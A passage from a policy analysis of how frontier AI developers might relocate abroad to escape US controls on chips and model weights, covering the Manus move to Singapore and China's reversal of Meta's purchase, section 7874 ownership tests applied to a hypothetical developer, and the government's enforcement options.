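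| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strong enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium estimated that with enforcement, the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of 6 times. By 2030, the gap would depend heavily on how fast China's own factories produced chips. Strong enforcement with fast Chinese production would leave the same gap as the transactional approach with slow production.

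These scenarios are not forecasts, and Rhodium thought a muddled course between the two was most likely. They also don't isolate the effect of the remote-access rule, because the enforcement scenario combines it with action against smuggling and the end of H200 licences. Ending those licences would not involve a look-through rule, since the buyers are openly in China.

### Tracing a company to its former home

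The export rules link a company to a parent or customer that the government distrusts, while a relocation rule would have to link it to a country it has left. The table shows how the rules would treat three companies in the Netherlands that want to buy 1,000 H100s.

| Dutch buyer | Headquarters test | Affiliates rule, if in force | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company, for its own use | Licence needed | Licence needed only if an owner is listed | Licence needed |
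| Dutch-owned cloud company, renting all the chips to a Chinese developer | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| AI developer that moved its headquarters and parent from San Francisco | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |

All three rules treat the developer from San Francisco as a Dutch company, regardless of where it was based last year, who its shareholders were or where it trained its models. Section 7874, by contrast, compares the new parent's shareholders with those of the old US company. A relocation rule could use the export rules' method of following the chain of ownership up to the ultimate parent, but it would also need something like section 7874's comparison to connect that parent to the old US company.

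The chip rules and a relocation rule would also restrict different companies. The chip rules mostly bind companies that sell or operate American chips, and these companies want to keep getting them. A relocation rule would have to bind the developer that left, which may already have a copy of its weights abroad.

The headquarters test has the same limitation for Chinese companies. If a developer in Beijing set up a subsidiary in Singapore, it would still count as Chinese. But if the founders moved the headquarters to Singapore and put the whole group under a Singaporean parent that was really based there, the company would no longer count as Chinese, even with the same founders, engineers and technology.

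## Manus and its move from China to Singapore

Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders built in Beijing, made a similar move in 2025, transferring its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. That December, Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought it. In April 2026 China ordered the parties to undo the sale, and they had done so by October. This is the clearest case so far of a government disregarding an AI developer's relocation.

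Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with several steps, such as screening CVs. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's Ministry of Commerce, likened it on state television to a manager that breaks a task into parts and assigns them to different language models, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*. The company relied largely on models trained by other developers, so the dispute concerned its software, data and engineers more than frontier model weights.

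### The move and the sale

Xiao Hong's company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, was founded in April 2022, and its engineers developed an early version of Manus. A legal analysis published by Chambers reports that a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., was set up around 2023. The founders therefore had a foreign company about two years before they moved their staff. They released Manus in March 2025, and that spring the US venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment.

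Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in June and July 2025. According to Chinese media reports collected by Asia Times, it cut its mainland team from more than 120 people to about 40 core members, who went to Singapore. The company also blocked users in China from its website. The business news site KrASIA cited access to advanced chips as a major reason for the move, along with the wishes of American investors and the disadvantages of being known as a Chinese AI company.

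US officials had reportedly been examining Benchmark's investment in Manus under rules that limit American funding of Chinese AI. Trivium China's *Will Beijing meddle in the Meta-Manus deal?* notes that this scrutiny seems to have faded after the move to Singapore, so relocating apparently worked as far as US officials were concerned.

On December 29 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The parties never disclosed the price, which press estimates put at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. By then Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

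### Beijing's review and the outcome

On January 8, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology trade and overseas investment, China Daily reported. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

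The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance to stay, not a formal ban. The foreign ministry said it had no information about the matter (Caixin, *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban*, 2026).

On April 27 the commission's security review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to cancel it. The one-sentence decision, reported in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Chinese law does not allow appeals against security review decisions, whereas the U.S. Chamber of Commerce challenged the Treasury's 2016 inversion rule in court and won on procedural grounds.

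Meta had already closed the deal. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August Manus told its users that it would become independent again and delete some of the data from its time under Meta.

According to a person close to the deal cited by the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Manus's original investors had already received their returns from Meta, and after the order, Tencent, Sequoia China and other investors raised money to buy the shares back. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that Manus's parent then announced more than $500 million of new investment on October 8, at a valuation of $4 billion. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors.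 Manus's owners are now mainly Chinese investors.

Manus did not have to move back to China. On December 3, Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reported that the company was still in Singapore, with more than 100 employees, and still had a presence in Japan and San Francisco. It is also hiring in Beijing and developing a product for the Chinese market.

### The investment law behind the order

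China acted under its Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since 2021. A foreign investor must notify the government before gaining "actual control" of a business in important information technology or other key technologies. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that control means owning more than half of the equity, or having material influence over the business with a smaller stake. A full review has stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days. If the government prohibits a deal that the parties have already completed, they must restore the situation that existed before the deal. State-affiliated commentators said that neither Meta nor Manus had given notice.

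The measures cover investment within China, but Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* called jurisdiction an open question. The Foreign Investment Law covers investments made "directly or indirectly", and Chambers suggests that officials treated the purchase as an indirect investment in a Chinese business. The order refers to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

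Other laws would have been harder to use. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), rules on technology exports and data transfers gave officials no power to reverse a change of ownership. A merger review would have been slow, and officials would have needed to show evidence of harm to competition and publish their reasons. China controls exports of some AI technology, but the catalogue entry that Chambers examined covers only items such as speech recognition designed for Chinese and minority languages. Nothing public shows that Manus's technology falls within it.

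The United States has also treated a business as Chinese even though its parent was incorporated elsewhere. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but Congress considered the app Chinese-controlled and required a divestiture. ByteDance could comply by moving TikTok's US business into a joint venture and keeping a 19.9 percent stake, whereas Meta had to give Manus back.

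### The links to China

The order gives no reasons, so the best evidence of what mattered comes from commentators close to the government. Zhu Youping, a researcher at a centre under the planning commission, said that regulators looked at the origin of the technology, the source of the data and the "ownership of talent", not where the company was registered. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) emphasized that Chinese engineers did the early research in China and Manus then moved its key people and technology abroad, leaving a hollowed-out business behind.

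Accounts differ on how much of Manus was left in China. TechNode (2026) reported that two Beijing affiliates were still active and had not legally separated from the group. *The Manus Decision* (2026), a memo by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the original Chinese company as dissolved. Officials had a company in China on which to base their case if TechNode is right, but relied almost entirely on Manus's history if the memo is right.

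The table compares these links with what section 7874 measures.

| Link to the former home | Manus | Section 7874 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company developed its technology | Early research in China | Not measured |
| Who developed it | Chinese engineers, many of whom moved | Counts where employees work, regardless of nationality or training |
| What stayed behind | Accounts differ | Not measured directly; the exception requires 25 percent of the group's business in the new parent's country |
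| Who owns the company | Meta, after the sale | Counts the old shareholders' stake in the new parent |

Section 7874 applies when the old owners remain, whereas China objected because a new foreign owner had taken control. Meta's promise to remove all Chinese owners would have helped under an ownership test like the American one, but it did not address China's objection.

If China had instead used a copy of section 7874, and the same investors had owned the group before and after the Singapore company took over, the ownership percentage would have been close to 100. The new parent would then have counted as Chinese unless at least 25 percent of the group's staff, payroll, assets and income were in Singapore. By December 2025 the group might have met the staff requirement, because the 40 people who moved would have made up 38 percent of its 105 employees.

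A Chinese version of section 7874 could have covered Manus's move to Singapore but not its sale to Meta, which was the part that Beijing stopped. Even if Meta had paid entirely in shares, Manus's former owners would have held only a tiny fraction of Meta.

### Acting at the sale

China announced its review about six months after the move and ten days after Manus announced the sale. The delay was partly because China's security review law applies when a foreign investor gains control, which does not happen when founders rearrange companies they already own. A lawyer quoted by CGTN argued that China could still review a sale that followed such a rearrangement.

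Chinese officials may have been able to challenge the move itself. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that the Ministry of Commerce was assessing whether Manus had needed an export licence to take its staff and technology to Singapore. The ministry has not announced a finding. If the export rules covered the technology, the licence requirement would have let the ministry intervene before Meta was involved.

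Unlike the Treasury's 2016 rule on serial acquisitions, the Chinese order applied to a deal that had already closed. But by then Meta had owned Manus for months and had started using its technology. The parties could return shares and money, and Manus could delete data, but Meta's engineers would still know what they had learned. Waiting for a sale before acting would be riskier with frontier weights, because a buyer could copy them on the first day.

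### Pressure on the founders

Chinese officials could not easily act against Meta or the Singapore company, but the founders had answered the summons and were in Beijing. In August, RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban after Manus cancelled the sale. The planning commission still had to approve the separation plan. By October both men were free to travel, and Xiao had been back to Singapore.

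This sequence suggests that China used the restrictions to secure compliance, although Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the restrictions existed. The restrictions may not have been decisive, since Meta might have complied anyway and Chinese investors supplied the money to repay it. China would have had less influence over the founders if they had stayed in Singapore. The US excise tax on executives of inverting companies is a much milder form of pressure than these restrictions.

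Singapore did not resist when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. In July its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China had not violated local law and that a technology company's home government decides whether the company may leave (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). A host country that was more eager to keep a developer, or had worse relations with the developer's former home, might have tried to protect the company.

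### A protected industry or a reason to start abroad

Supporters of the order see it as protecting technology that China helped create. The Chambers analysis, which takes the perspective of a Chinese disputes lawyer, argues that some teams use China's engineers, data and cheap electricity to build a product, then change the company's legal home and sell the business to a large American firm. Zhou thinks Beijing may have feared that the sale would strengthen the United States at China's expense. The order worked at least on ownership, since Chinese investors now lead a company worth about twice what Meta reportedly paid. It is harder to judge whether the order prevented a security threat, because the government has not identified one.

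The order also gives founders a reason to leave earlier. If a company's research history ties it to China, the safest course is to do the research elsewhere. KrASIA had already observed in July 2025 that young companies would find it easier to relocate early than to dismantle their operations later. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports a chilling effect on Chinese technology founders. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reports that, at about the same time, China's securities regulator tightened its approach to "red chip" structures, in which a foreign holding company owns a Chinese business. Founders may therefore find it harder to stay in China and raise foreign capital through an offshore parent.

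Buyers may also leave a company's Chinese operations out of a deal. China recently blocked Japan's SoftBank from buying a robotics business from Switzerland's ABB for $5.4 billion, because the sale included operations in China. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the parties are considering excluding those operations. Meta could not have done the same with Manus, because the technology and team it wanted had come from China.

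Starting a company in Singapore might not be enough for a founder who hires engineers from China, because the official commentary counts talent as a link to China by itself. Chambers acknowledges that it is hard to know in advance how much connection to China is too much. That uncertainty could discourage foreign buyers from bidding for companies with Chinese roots, but it also gives the most cautious founders a reason to avoid hiring or doing research in China at all.

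## Which departures an ownership test would catch

Chinese officials disregarded Manus's move because of where its technology and engineers came from. An American rule modeled on section 7874 would instead compare a company's owners before and after a move. One published bill would apply such a comparison to AI companies, but only for tax purposes.

### A Senate bill on AI companies that invert

On June 18, 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which would tax large AI companies by requiring them to issue new shares to the government until it owned half of each. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics.

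Losing half its stock would give a company a strong reason to leave, and critics quoted in Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) predicted that the bill would do just that by leading to offshoring. The bill's anti-inversion clause is meant to prevent offshoring, according to a summary with the same title as the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

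Under the text of the U.S. Senate bill, a foreign company that acquires substantially all of a US AI company's property would count as American in either of two cases:

- The US company's old shareholders hold more than 50 percent of the foreign company, by vote or value, because they held the old stock.
- The group's management is primarily in the United States, along with at least 25 percent of its employees, payroll, assets or income.

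The bill keeps the exception for groups with substantial business in the parent's country. That exception is harder to meet than the 25 percent condition in the management test. A group with an Irish parent qualifies for the exception only if Ireland has at least a quarter of each of the group's staff, payroll, assets and income. Under the management test, a group counts as American if its managers are in the United States and at least a quarter of any one of those four is there too.

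The clause resembles Representative Doggett's bill from February, except that it covers only AI companies. It would treat the parent as American for tax purposes but would not require a licence to send model weights abroad. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. No published proposal appears to use an ownership test for controls on model weights.

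### An invented developer

Larkspur, an imaginary AI developer worth $900 billion, illustrates what such a proposal would do. It has a Delaware charter, its executives and most of its staff work in San Francisco, and it trains its models in Virginia. It does very little business abroad.

Suppose Congress requires American developers to get a licence before sending the weights of their best models to anyone in another country or to any foreign company. The requirement applies wherever they trained the models. To decide whether a developer that has moved is still American, Congress copies the 80 percent test from section 7874. Larkspur wants to escape the requirement and considers five ways of leaving.

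Congress would also have to decide how to treat ownership between 60 and 80 percent. In that range, Section 7874 still treats the parent as foreign but taxes property that the old US company transfers to it. A similar rule for model weights could require a licence for transfers from Larkspur to its new parent without covering the parent's own later models.

### A new parent with the same shareholders

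Larkspur could create an Irish company and exchange every Larkspur share for a share in it. The old shareholders would then own 100 percent of the new parent, so it would count as American under the ownership test.

Selling the shares afterwards would not help a developer avoid the test. In an example from IRS (2014), a shareholder receives 100 shares in the new foreign parent and sells 25 of them under a contract signed in connection with the deal. All 100 still count as the old shareholder's.

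A developer could not avoid the rule by waiting, either. Under the regulations in IRS (2022), a parent that counts as American when the deal closes keeps that status even if it would pass the ownership or activity test later. This makes the rule hard to evade, but it also means that Larkspur would still be an American developer even if it really did move all its laboratories to Ireland five years after the exchange.

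### A merger with a smaller foreign developer

Under the formula for a simple merger, Larkspur needs a foreign partner worth more than $225 billion to get below 80 percent and more than $600 billion to get below 60 percent. The table also shows the Senate bill's 50 percent ownership test but omits its management test.

| Partner's value ($ billion) | Ownership percentage | Parent under the 80 percent test | Parent under the Senate bill's ownership test |
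|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 98.5 | American | American |
| 140 | 86.5 | American | American |
| 225 | 80 | American | American |
| 400 | 69.2 | Foreign | American |
| 900 | 50 | Foreign | Foreign |

Independent developers outside the United States have been far too small for a merger with one to avoid the ownership test. Investors valued France's Mistral at €11.7 billion (about $14 billion) in September 2025 and Manus at $4 billion in October 2026. Even a partner worth ten times Mistral's 2025 valuation would leave the ownership percentage above 86.

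Some foreign companies are large enough, but most are not primarily AI developers. China's Tencent and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML were both worth more than $225 billion in late 2025. If Larkspur merged with Tencent, it would have a Chinese parent and lose access to advanced chips. A merger with ASML could work under the 80 percent test, because section 7874 doesn't require the two companies to be in the same business. Larkspur would still have to persuade ASML's shareholders to become minority owners of an AI company.

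A rich backer could not easily create a partner of the right size. Suppose a government fund puts $130 billion in cash into a foreign developer worth $100 billion. The developer's new value of $230 billion would bring Larkspur's percentage down to 79.6. But more than half of the developer's property would be cash, so the Treasury's rule on passive assets would exclude a matching share of its stock and raise the percentage to 90. Spending the cash on data centres first might not help, because the regulation reproduced by Tax Notes treats property like cash if it was bought with cash in a transaction related to the merger.

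### Moving the weights or a research unit

Larkspur could keep its Delaware parent and send its weights to an Irish subsidiary. The ownership test would not apply, because Larkspur's shareholders would receive no shares in the subsidiary and the subsidiary would not acquire substantially all of Larkspur's property. Nor would the test be needed, because Larkspur would still be an American developer and so would need a licence to send the weights.

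A spin-off is harder to catch. Suppose the research unit and the weights make up a third of Larkspur's value, and Larkspur transfers them to a new Irish company and gives that company's shares to its own shareholders. Larkspur's shareholders would own 100 percent of the Irish company, but it would have acquired only a third of Larkspur's property, so the test would probably not apply. Larkspur would need a licence to transfer the weights, but the Irish company could train new models outside the control.

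If the research unit had already been a separate US subsidiary, the Irish company would have acquired all of that subsidiary's property and would instead count as American under the Treasury's rule on spin-offs. The outcome therefore depends on how Larkspur had organized its business years earlier.

Larkspur could not avoid the test by breaking itself up completely. In one IRS example, a US company transfers a quarter of its property to each of four foreign companies and distributes their shares to its owner. The regulations treat each of the four as having acquired substantially all of the property.

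A rule about acquiring property is also a poor fit for weights, because Larkspur can keep the original and send a copy that the recipient can run.

### A sale to a larger foreign group

Suppose a foreign group worth $2 trillion buys Larkspur with its own shares. Larkspur's former shareholders own 31 percent of the combined company, so it counts as foreign under both the 80 percent test and the Senate bill's 50 percent test. If the group pays in cash instead, the former shareholders own none of the combined company.

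To stop such a sale, the United States would have to use a separate foreign investment review, like the one China used against Manus.

A stricter ownership test could even encourage such sales. While Medtronic's purchase of Covidien was pending, PPI, a think tank, warned that legislation requiring at least 50 percent foreign ownership would show foreign companies how to gain access to US companies' overseas cash by buying them. Larkspur might also sell itself if that were the only legal way to leave. But its owners would have to want to sell, and most founders who object to a weight control probably also want to keep control of their company.

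### Staff who resign and start again

Larkspur's founders and 200 of its researchers could resign, move to London and start a new company with money from new investors. The new company would acquire nothing from Larkspur, and nobody would receive shares in it in exchange for Larkspur stock. The ownership percentage would therefore be zero, even if the founders owned large stakes in both companies.

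Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that this kind of departure would probably fail commercially. To become fully independent of the US government, a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. Individuals could probably leave with their own money, but what they remember would probably not be enough to compete with the developers that stayed.

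Anthropic is some evidence on the other side. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and made it one of the world's leading developers within a few years, which shows that a small group can rebuild a research program. But they did so in San Francisco, with American investors and easy access to chips, so their success doesn't show that they could have done it in a country the US government was trying to cut off.

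### Funding rounds and share classes

The percentages above assume that each company has one kind of share and raises no money during the move. AI developers raise money often, and many give founders extra votes. The table shows four ways $300 billion of new money, property or business could be added when Larkspur puts a foreign parent over itself.

| What happens alongside the move | Old shareholders' real stake by value (percent) | Percentage the test uses |
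|---|---|---|
| Parent sells $300 billion of new shares for cash | 75 | 100 |
| Foreign cloud company contributes $300 billion of data centres for shares | 75 | 75, unless the purpose is avoidance |
| Larkspur merges with a $300 billion partner and its founders get extra votes | 75 | 85.7 |
| Larkspur's shareholders also contribute a $300 billion foreign business they already own | 100 | 75 |

In the first case, the new investors own a quarter of the company, but the ownership test excludes their shares, just as it excludes shares sold in a related public offering. The IRS's *Disregard of certain stock related to the acquisition (temporary)* (2014) treats private sales of shares the same way, as The Tax Adviser's *Regs. Define Disregarded Stock for Purposes of Sec. 7874 Inversion Transactions* (2014) explains. This matters for AI developers because they raise so much money privately.

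Raising the money before the move would not reduce the ownership percentage either. The investors would already be Larkspur shareholders when it moved, so their stock in the new parent would count toward the percentage. Larkspur could be mostly foreign-owned when it left and still have an ownership percentage of 100.

If the investor instead pays with data centres, which are neither cash nor securities, the shares count unless avoiding the law was a principal purpose of acquiring the data centres. An AI developer has an obvious business reason to want data centres, so that purpose would be hard to prove. The regulations exclude shares issued in return for an investor's promise to pay, but it is less clear how they would treat a promise of computing time.

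In the third case, the founders own $100 billion of Larkspur's stock and receive shares with ten votes for every ordinary vote. If each $1 billion of ordinary stock carries one vote, Larkspur's shareholders have 1,800 votes and the partner's shareholders have 300. Larkspur's shareholders thus have 85.7 percent of the votes, but 75 percent of the value. The company counts as American because section 7874 applies if either figure reaches the threshold. Giving the founders fewer votes could not bring the higher figure below 75 percent, because everyone's share of the value would stay the same.

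In the last case, the same people own everything before and after the move, but only the shares they receive for Larkspur count toward the ownership percentage. In a smaller example from the IRS regulations, one person owns a US company worth $40 and a foreign company worth $60 and puts both under a new foreign parent. That person owns 100 percent of the parent, but the test counts only 40 percent. Founders who already own a large foreign business could use this rule to leave without giving up any control.

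Warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, can also affect the calculation. Suppose Larkspur merges with a partner worth $200 billion, and a chip supplier holds a warrant to buy $70 billion of the partner's shares for $20 billion. The warrant counts as $50 billion of stock, which lowers Larkspur's percentage by value from 81.8 to 78.3. But warrants normally carry no votes under the regulations, so the percentage by vote stays at 81.8 and the company counts as American.

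### Four other tests

Congress could use something other than ownership to decide whether Larkspur or its models are still American.

Under the Senate bill, a company is managed and controlled in the United States if substantially all the executives who make its day-to-day decisions work there, whatever their titles. Larkspur might send three of its ten top executives to Dublin to avoid meeting this test. Treasury regulations would then have to settle whether the seven who remained were "substantially all."

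Larkspur could count as American if at least a quarter of its staff or computing power was in the United States. The law would have to count rented chips, since a developer that trains its models in Amazon's data centres does not own the chips. Moving computing power is difficult because, according to Redwood Research, the main suppliers of data centres to frontier developers are Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States.

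The control could cover any weights trained in the United States, whoever owns them now. Developers often train a model in stages, so the law would need to specify whether the control covers a model that Larkspur trains in Virginia and fine-tunes in Dublin.

**Nationality.** A company could count as American if most of its founders and senior researchers were US citizens. This would resemble the idea of "ownership of talent" in the Chinese commentary on Manus.

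The table shows which departures each test would catch. It assumes that Larkspur's executives and staff stay in San Francisco in the new-parent, merger and sale cases, but that the research unit moves to Ireland in the spin-off. The foreign buyer runs its group from abroad. Most of Larkspur's senior researchers are American.

| Departure | Ownership (80 percent) | Management | Staff and computing power | Place of training | Nationality |
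|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New parent, same shareholders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merger with a smaller foreign developer | Yes, if the partner is worth $225 billion or less | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spin-off of the research unit and weights | Usually no | No | No | Yes, for existing weights | Yes |
| Sale to a larger foreign group | No | No | Yes, if the law tests Larkspur separately | Yes | Yes, if the law tests Larkspur separately |
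| Staff start a new company abroad | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The management test adds nothing to the ownership test for a simple change of parent, but it also covers a merger with a very large partner if Larkspur's executives stay in charge from San Francisco. The test based on staff and computing power can also cover the sale, but the result depends on whether the law examines the developer or the whole group, because Larkspur's few thousand employees would be a tiny part of a foreign conglomerate's workforce.

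Only the nationality test catches all five departures, and its result depends on the citizenship of Larkspur's senior researchers. If most of them were Canadian, Indian or Chinese citizens, the test would miss all five, including the exchange of shares that the ownership test catches easily.

### Companies caught by mistake

An ownership test can catch a real merger with a foreign company. Suppose Larkspur combines with a French developer worth $100 billion and moves its headquarters and executives to Paris. Larkspur's former shareholders own 90 percent of the combined company, so the French parent counts as American unless at least a quarter of the group's business is in France. The control would then cover models that French engineers developed in France before the merger.

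Lowering the threshold to 50 percent would catch more such mergers. The Congressional Research Service reported the objection that section 7874 had already stopped inversions done only for tax, and that amending it could affect legitimate cross-border mergers. The objection is weaker for controls on model weights, because a merger with a good business purpose could still put dangerous weights under a foreign parent.

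The rule on shares sold for cash can turn a foreign takeover into an inversion. Suppose foreign investors put $846 billion into a new foreign company, which buys Larkspur with that cash and $54 billion of its own stock. Larkspur's old shareholders then own 6 percent of the new company. The rule excludes the investors' shares because they paid cash for them, so the ownership percentage is 54/54, or 100. The new company would therefore count as American even though foreign investors own 94 percent of it.

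The IRS made an exception for cases in which the old shareholders keep less than 5 percent. The Tax Adviser reports that most tax practitioners welcomed the exception, but many thought the 5 percent limit was too low and the rules still caught too many deals.

A rule copied from section 7874 would mostly not cover a developer that was never American, even if Americans own nearly all of it. Suppose a company starts in Toronto and sells 70 percent of its stock to California venture capital funds. The funds did not receive their shares in exchange for stock in a US company, so the ownership test wouldn't apply. A simpler rule that counted American shareholders would cover the company, but it might lead foreign founders to refuse American money.

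The test could catch the Toronto company if it had incorporated in Delaware to please its investors. Putting a Canadian parent over itself later would be an inversion with an ownership percentage of 100. It could probably use the exception for companies that do real business in the parent's country, but not if the parent were Irish. The test would then treat it as a departing American developer, even though its founders and laboratories had always been in Toronto.

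Other tests would catch different companies by mistake:

- A pure management test would cover a Swiss developer whose chief executive and senior team happened to live in New York. The Senate bill reduces this problem by requiring significant US business and an acquisition of a US AI company.
- A test based on staff and computing power would cover a Japanese developer that rented most of its chips in Virginia. It could escape by renting them elsewhere, which would hurt American cloud companies without making the model any safer.
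- A test based on the place of training would cover the same Japanese developer's weights even after it moved all its work home.
- A nationality test would cover a Paris start-up founded by three Americans who had never worked for a US developer. Foreign companies would have a reason not to hire Americans, just as the Manus order gives cautious founders a reason not to hire in China.

### Existing weights and later models

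Congress can require a licence to send the weights of models Larkspur has already trained abroad or to give a foreign company access to them, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. It wouldn't need to decide whether Larkspur is still American. A new Irish parent could own Larkspur, but Larkspur would need a licence to give the parent the weights. The same would be true after a merger, spin-off or sale, and staff who resigned could not lawfully take a copy with them.

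*The Global Compute Cartel*, by the newsletter writer karimalmansour, compares export controls with investment treaties. Many treaties protect an investor according to where it is incorporated, so companies create Dutch or Luxembourg holding companies to qualify. A company that owns a mine can change its legal nationality this way without moving the mine. Export controls are harder to avoid by reincorporating because they follow the origin of the technology. A chip design developed in the United States remains American technology after its owner sells it to a company in Singapore.

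The comparison works well for existing weights if the law controls them. The Commerce Department never enforced the Diffusion Rule's control on weights and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so Congress or the department would have to create a new control.

A control on existing weights would become much less useful as developers trained better models. Suppose Larkspur's Irish parent builds a laboratory in Dublin and trains a new model there two years after the move. If the laboratory started from Larkspur's old weights, the law could treat the new model as a modified version. If it trained the model from scratch, no weights would have left the United States, and the law would need some other connection, such as American chips or training software. Chips are the stronger connection because regulators can identify them, whereas researchers can rewrite software and reuse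 methods they remember.

An ownership test could provide the missing connection when the shareholders stay the same. The Irish parent would count as an American developer, so Larkspur's hypothetical control would cover the Dublin model even if the laboratory used no American technology. The same would be true after most mergers with smaller developers. But the test would not cover new models trained by a foreign buyer or by a company that former employees started, and it would usually not cover those trained by a research unit that Larkspur had spun off.

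## What a government could enforce against a developer that has left

An ownership test could let US law treat a model trained in Dublin as American, but the US government would still have to get an Irish company to obey. The IRS rarely has this problem with inverted companies, because most of them kept large businesses in the United States. A developer that had really moved might have little left there, and its model weights might already be abroad.

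### Collecting a tax and preventing a copy

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, puts an Irish parent company over itself in 2027 and underpays its US tax by $1 billion. If the IRS notices in 2030, it can bill Larkspur for about $1.23 billion, assuming interest of 7 percent a year. The interest makes up for the three-year delay. If Larkspur refuses to pay, the IRS can take the money from its US bank accounts or from what American customers owe it.

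If Larkspur instead sends controlled weights to its Irish parent in 2027 and officials find out in 2030, no payment can undo the transfer. The parent has had the model for three years and may have passed it on. A court could order it to delete the weights, but it would be hard to prove that no other copy existed. Publishing the weights would be even worse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can get around its safeguards by training it further.

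The threat of a fine can still prevent some transfers. Let G be what a company expects to gain by breaking the control, p the chance that the government finds out, and F the fine it can actually collect. A company that cares only about money obeys if

p × F > G

If the gain is $50 billion and the chance of discovery is 90 percent, a fine must exceed $55.6 billion to deter a developer. No fine would deter a developer with only $30 billion of property and income within reach of US courts. The early inverters left nearly their whole business within reach, but a fine becomes less effective as a developer moves more of its business away.

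Bans on government contracts, which Congress used against inverted companies, might add little deterrence. Bloomfield and Gordon report that federal purchases make up less than 1 percent of sales at companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet. Prison sentences for executives could be a stronger deterrent, at least to those who want to visit the United States again.

### Look-back periods and earlier starting dates

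Congress could backdate section 7874 because the statute only changed what companies owed in tax. A backdated control on model weights could not bring back weights that had already left the country. The Constitution also forbids retroactive criminal punishment, so the government could not jail anyone for a transfer that was legal at the time. It could still refuse to grant the developer licences for new chips.

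Backdating also gave companies no reason to rush to invert before the tax rules passed. But backdating a control on AI would not bring back weights that a developer had sent to Dublin before Congress voted. A control therefore needs to take effect as soon as it is announced. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic did, but the AI Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to comply with most of its requirements.

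The Treasury's look-back rule on large dividends would not carry over either. The IRS can calculate as if the company had kept the money, but disregarding the transfer of a file would not take the file away from whoever received it.

A look-back period could still help decide which developers a control covers. Congress could, for example, treat a developer as American for any model it finishes within three years after moving its headquarters abroad. Because these models would not yet exist when the developer left, the government would have a chance to act before anyone copied them.

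### The case that a frontier developer could not leave

A government could avoid most of these problems by stopping the developer from leaving. Redwood Research argued in 2026 that the US president could easily do this under existing powers, without asking Congress.

A fully independent developer would have to take its chips with it, among other things, and the president could use export controls to stop them from leaving. Moving a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner doesn't sell it. Smuggling them out would be hard, because smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, a frontier developer would need millions, and the government knows where its data centres are. If the developer abandoned its chips and tried to buy new ones abroad, officials could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any manufacturer that supplied it.

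The president could cut off the developer's funding under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The act lets a president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood thinks frontier AI passing out of US control would probably qualify. A developer under such an order would lose its American banks and investors, as well as nearly every large foreign bank, because those banks want to keep doing business in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs under the act, but Redwood thinks an order against a developer would be different because tariffs are taxes and not outright prohibitions.

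That leaves intellectual property, including the weights. A company that left them behind would lose much of its progress. Redwood argues that if the company took them illegally, others would probably notice, because a highly capable model would appear without the long training run needed to produce it.

Redwood concludes that developers cannot prevent regulation by threatening to leave. It also thinks blocking a departure would be much easier than nationalizing a developer, because a president generally cannot seize private property without Congress's consent.

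### Data centres abroad
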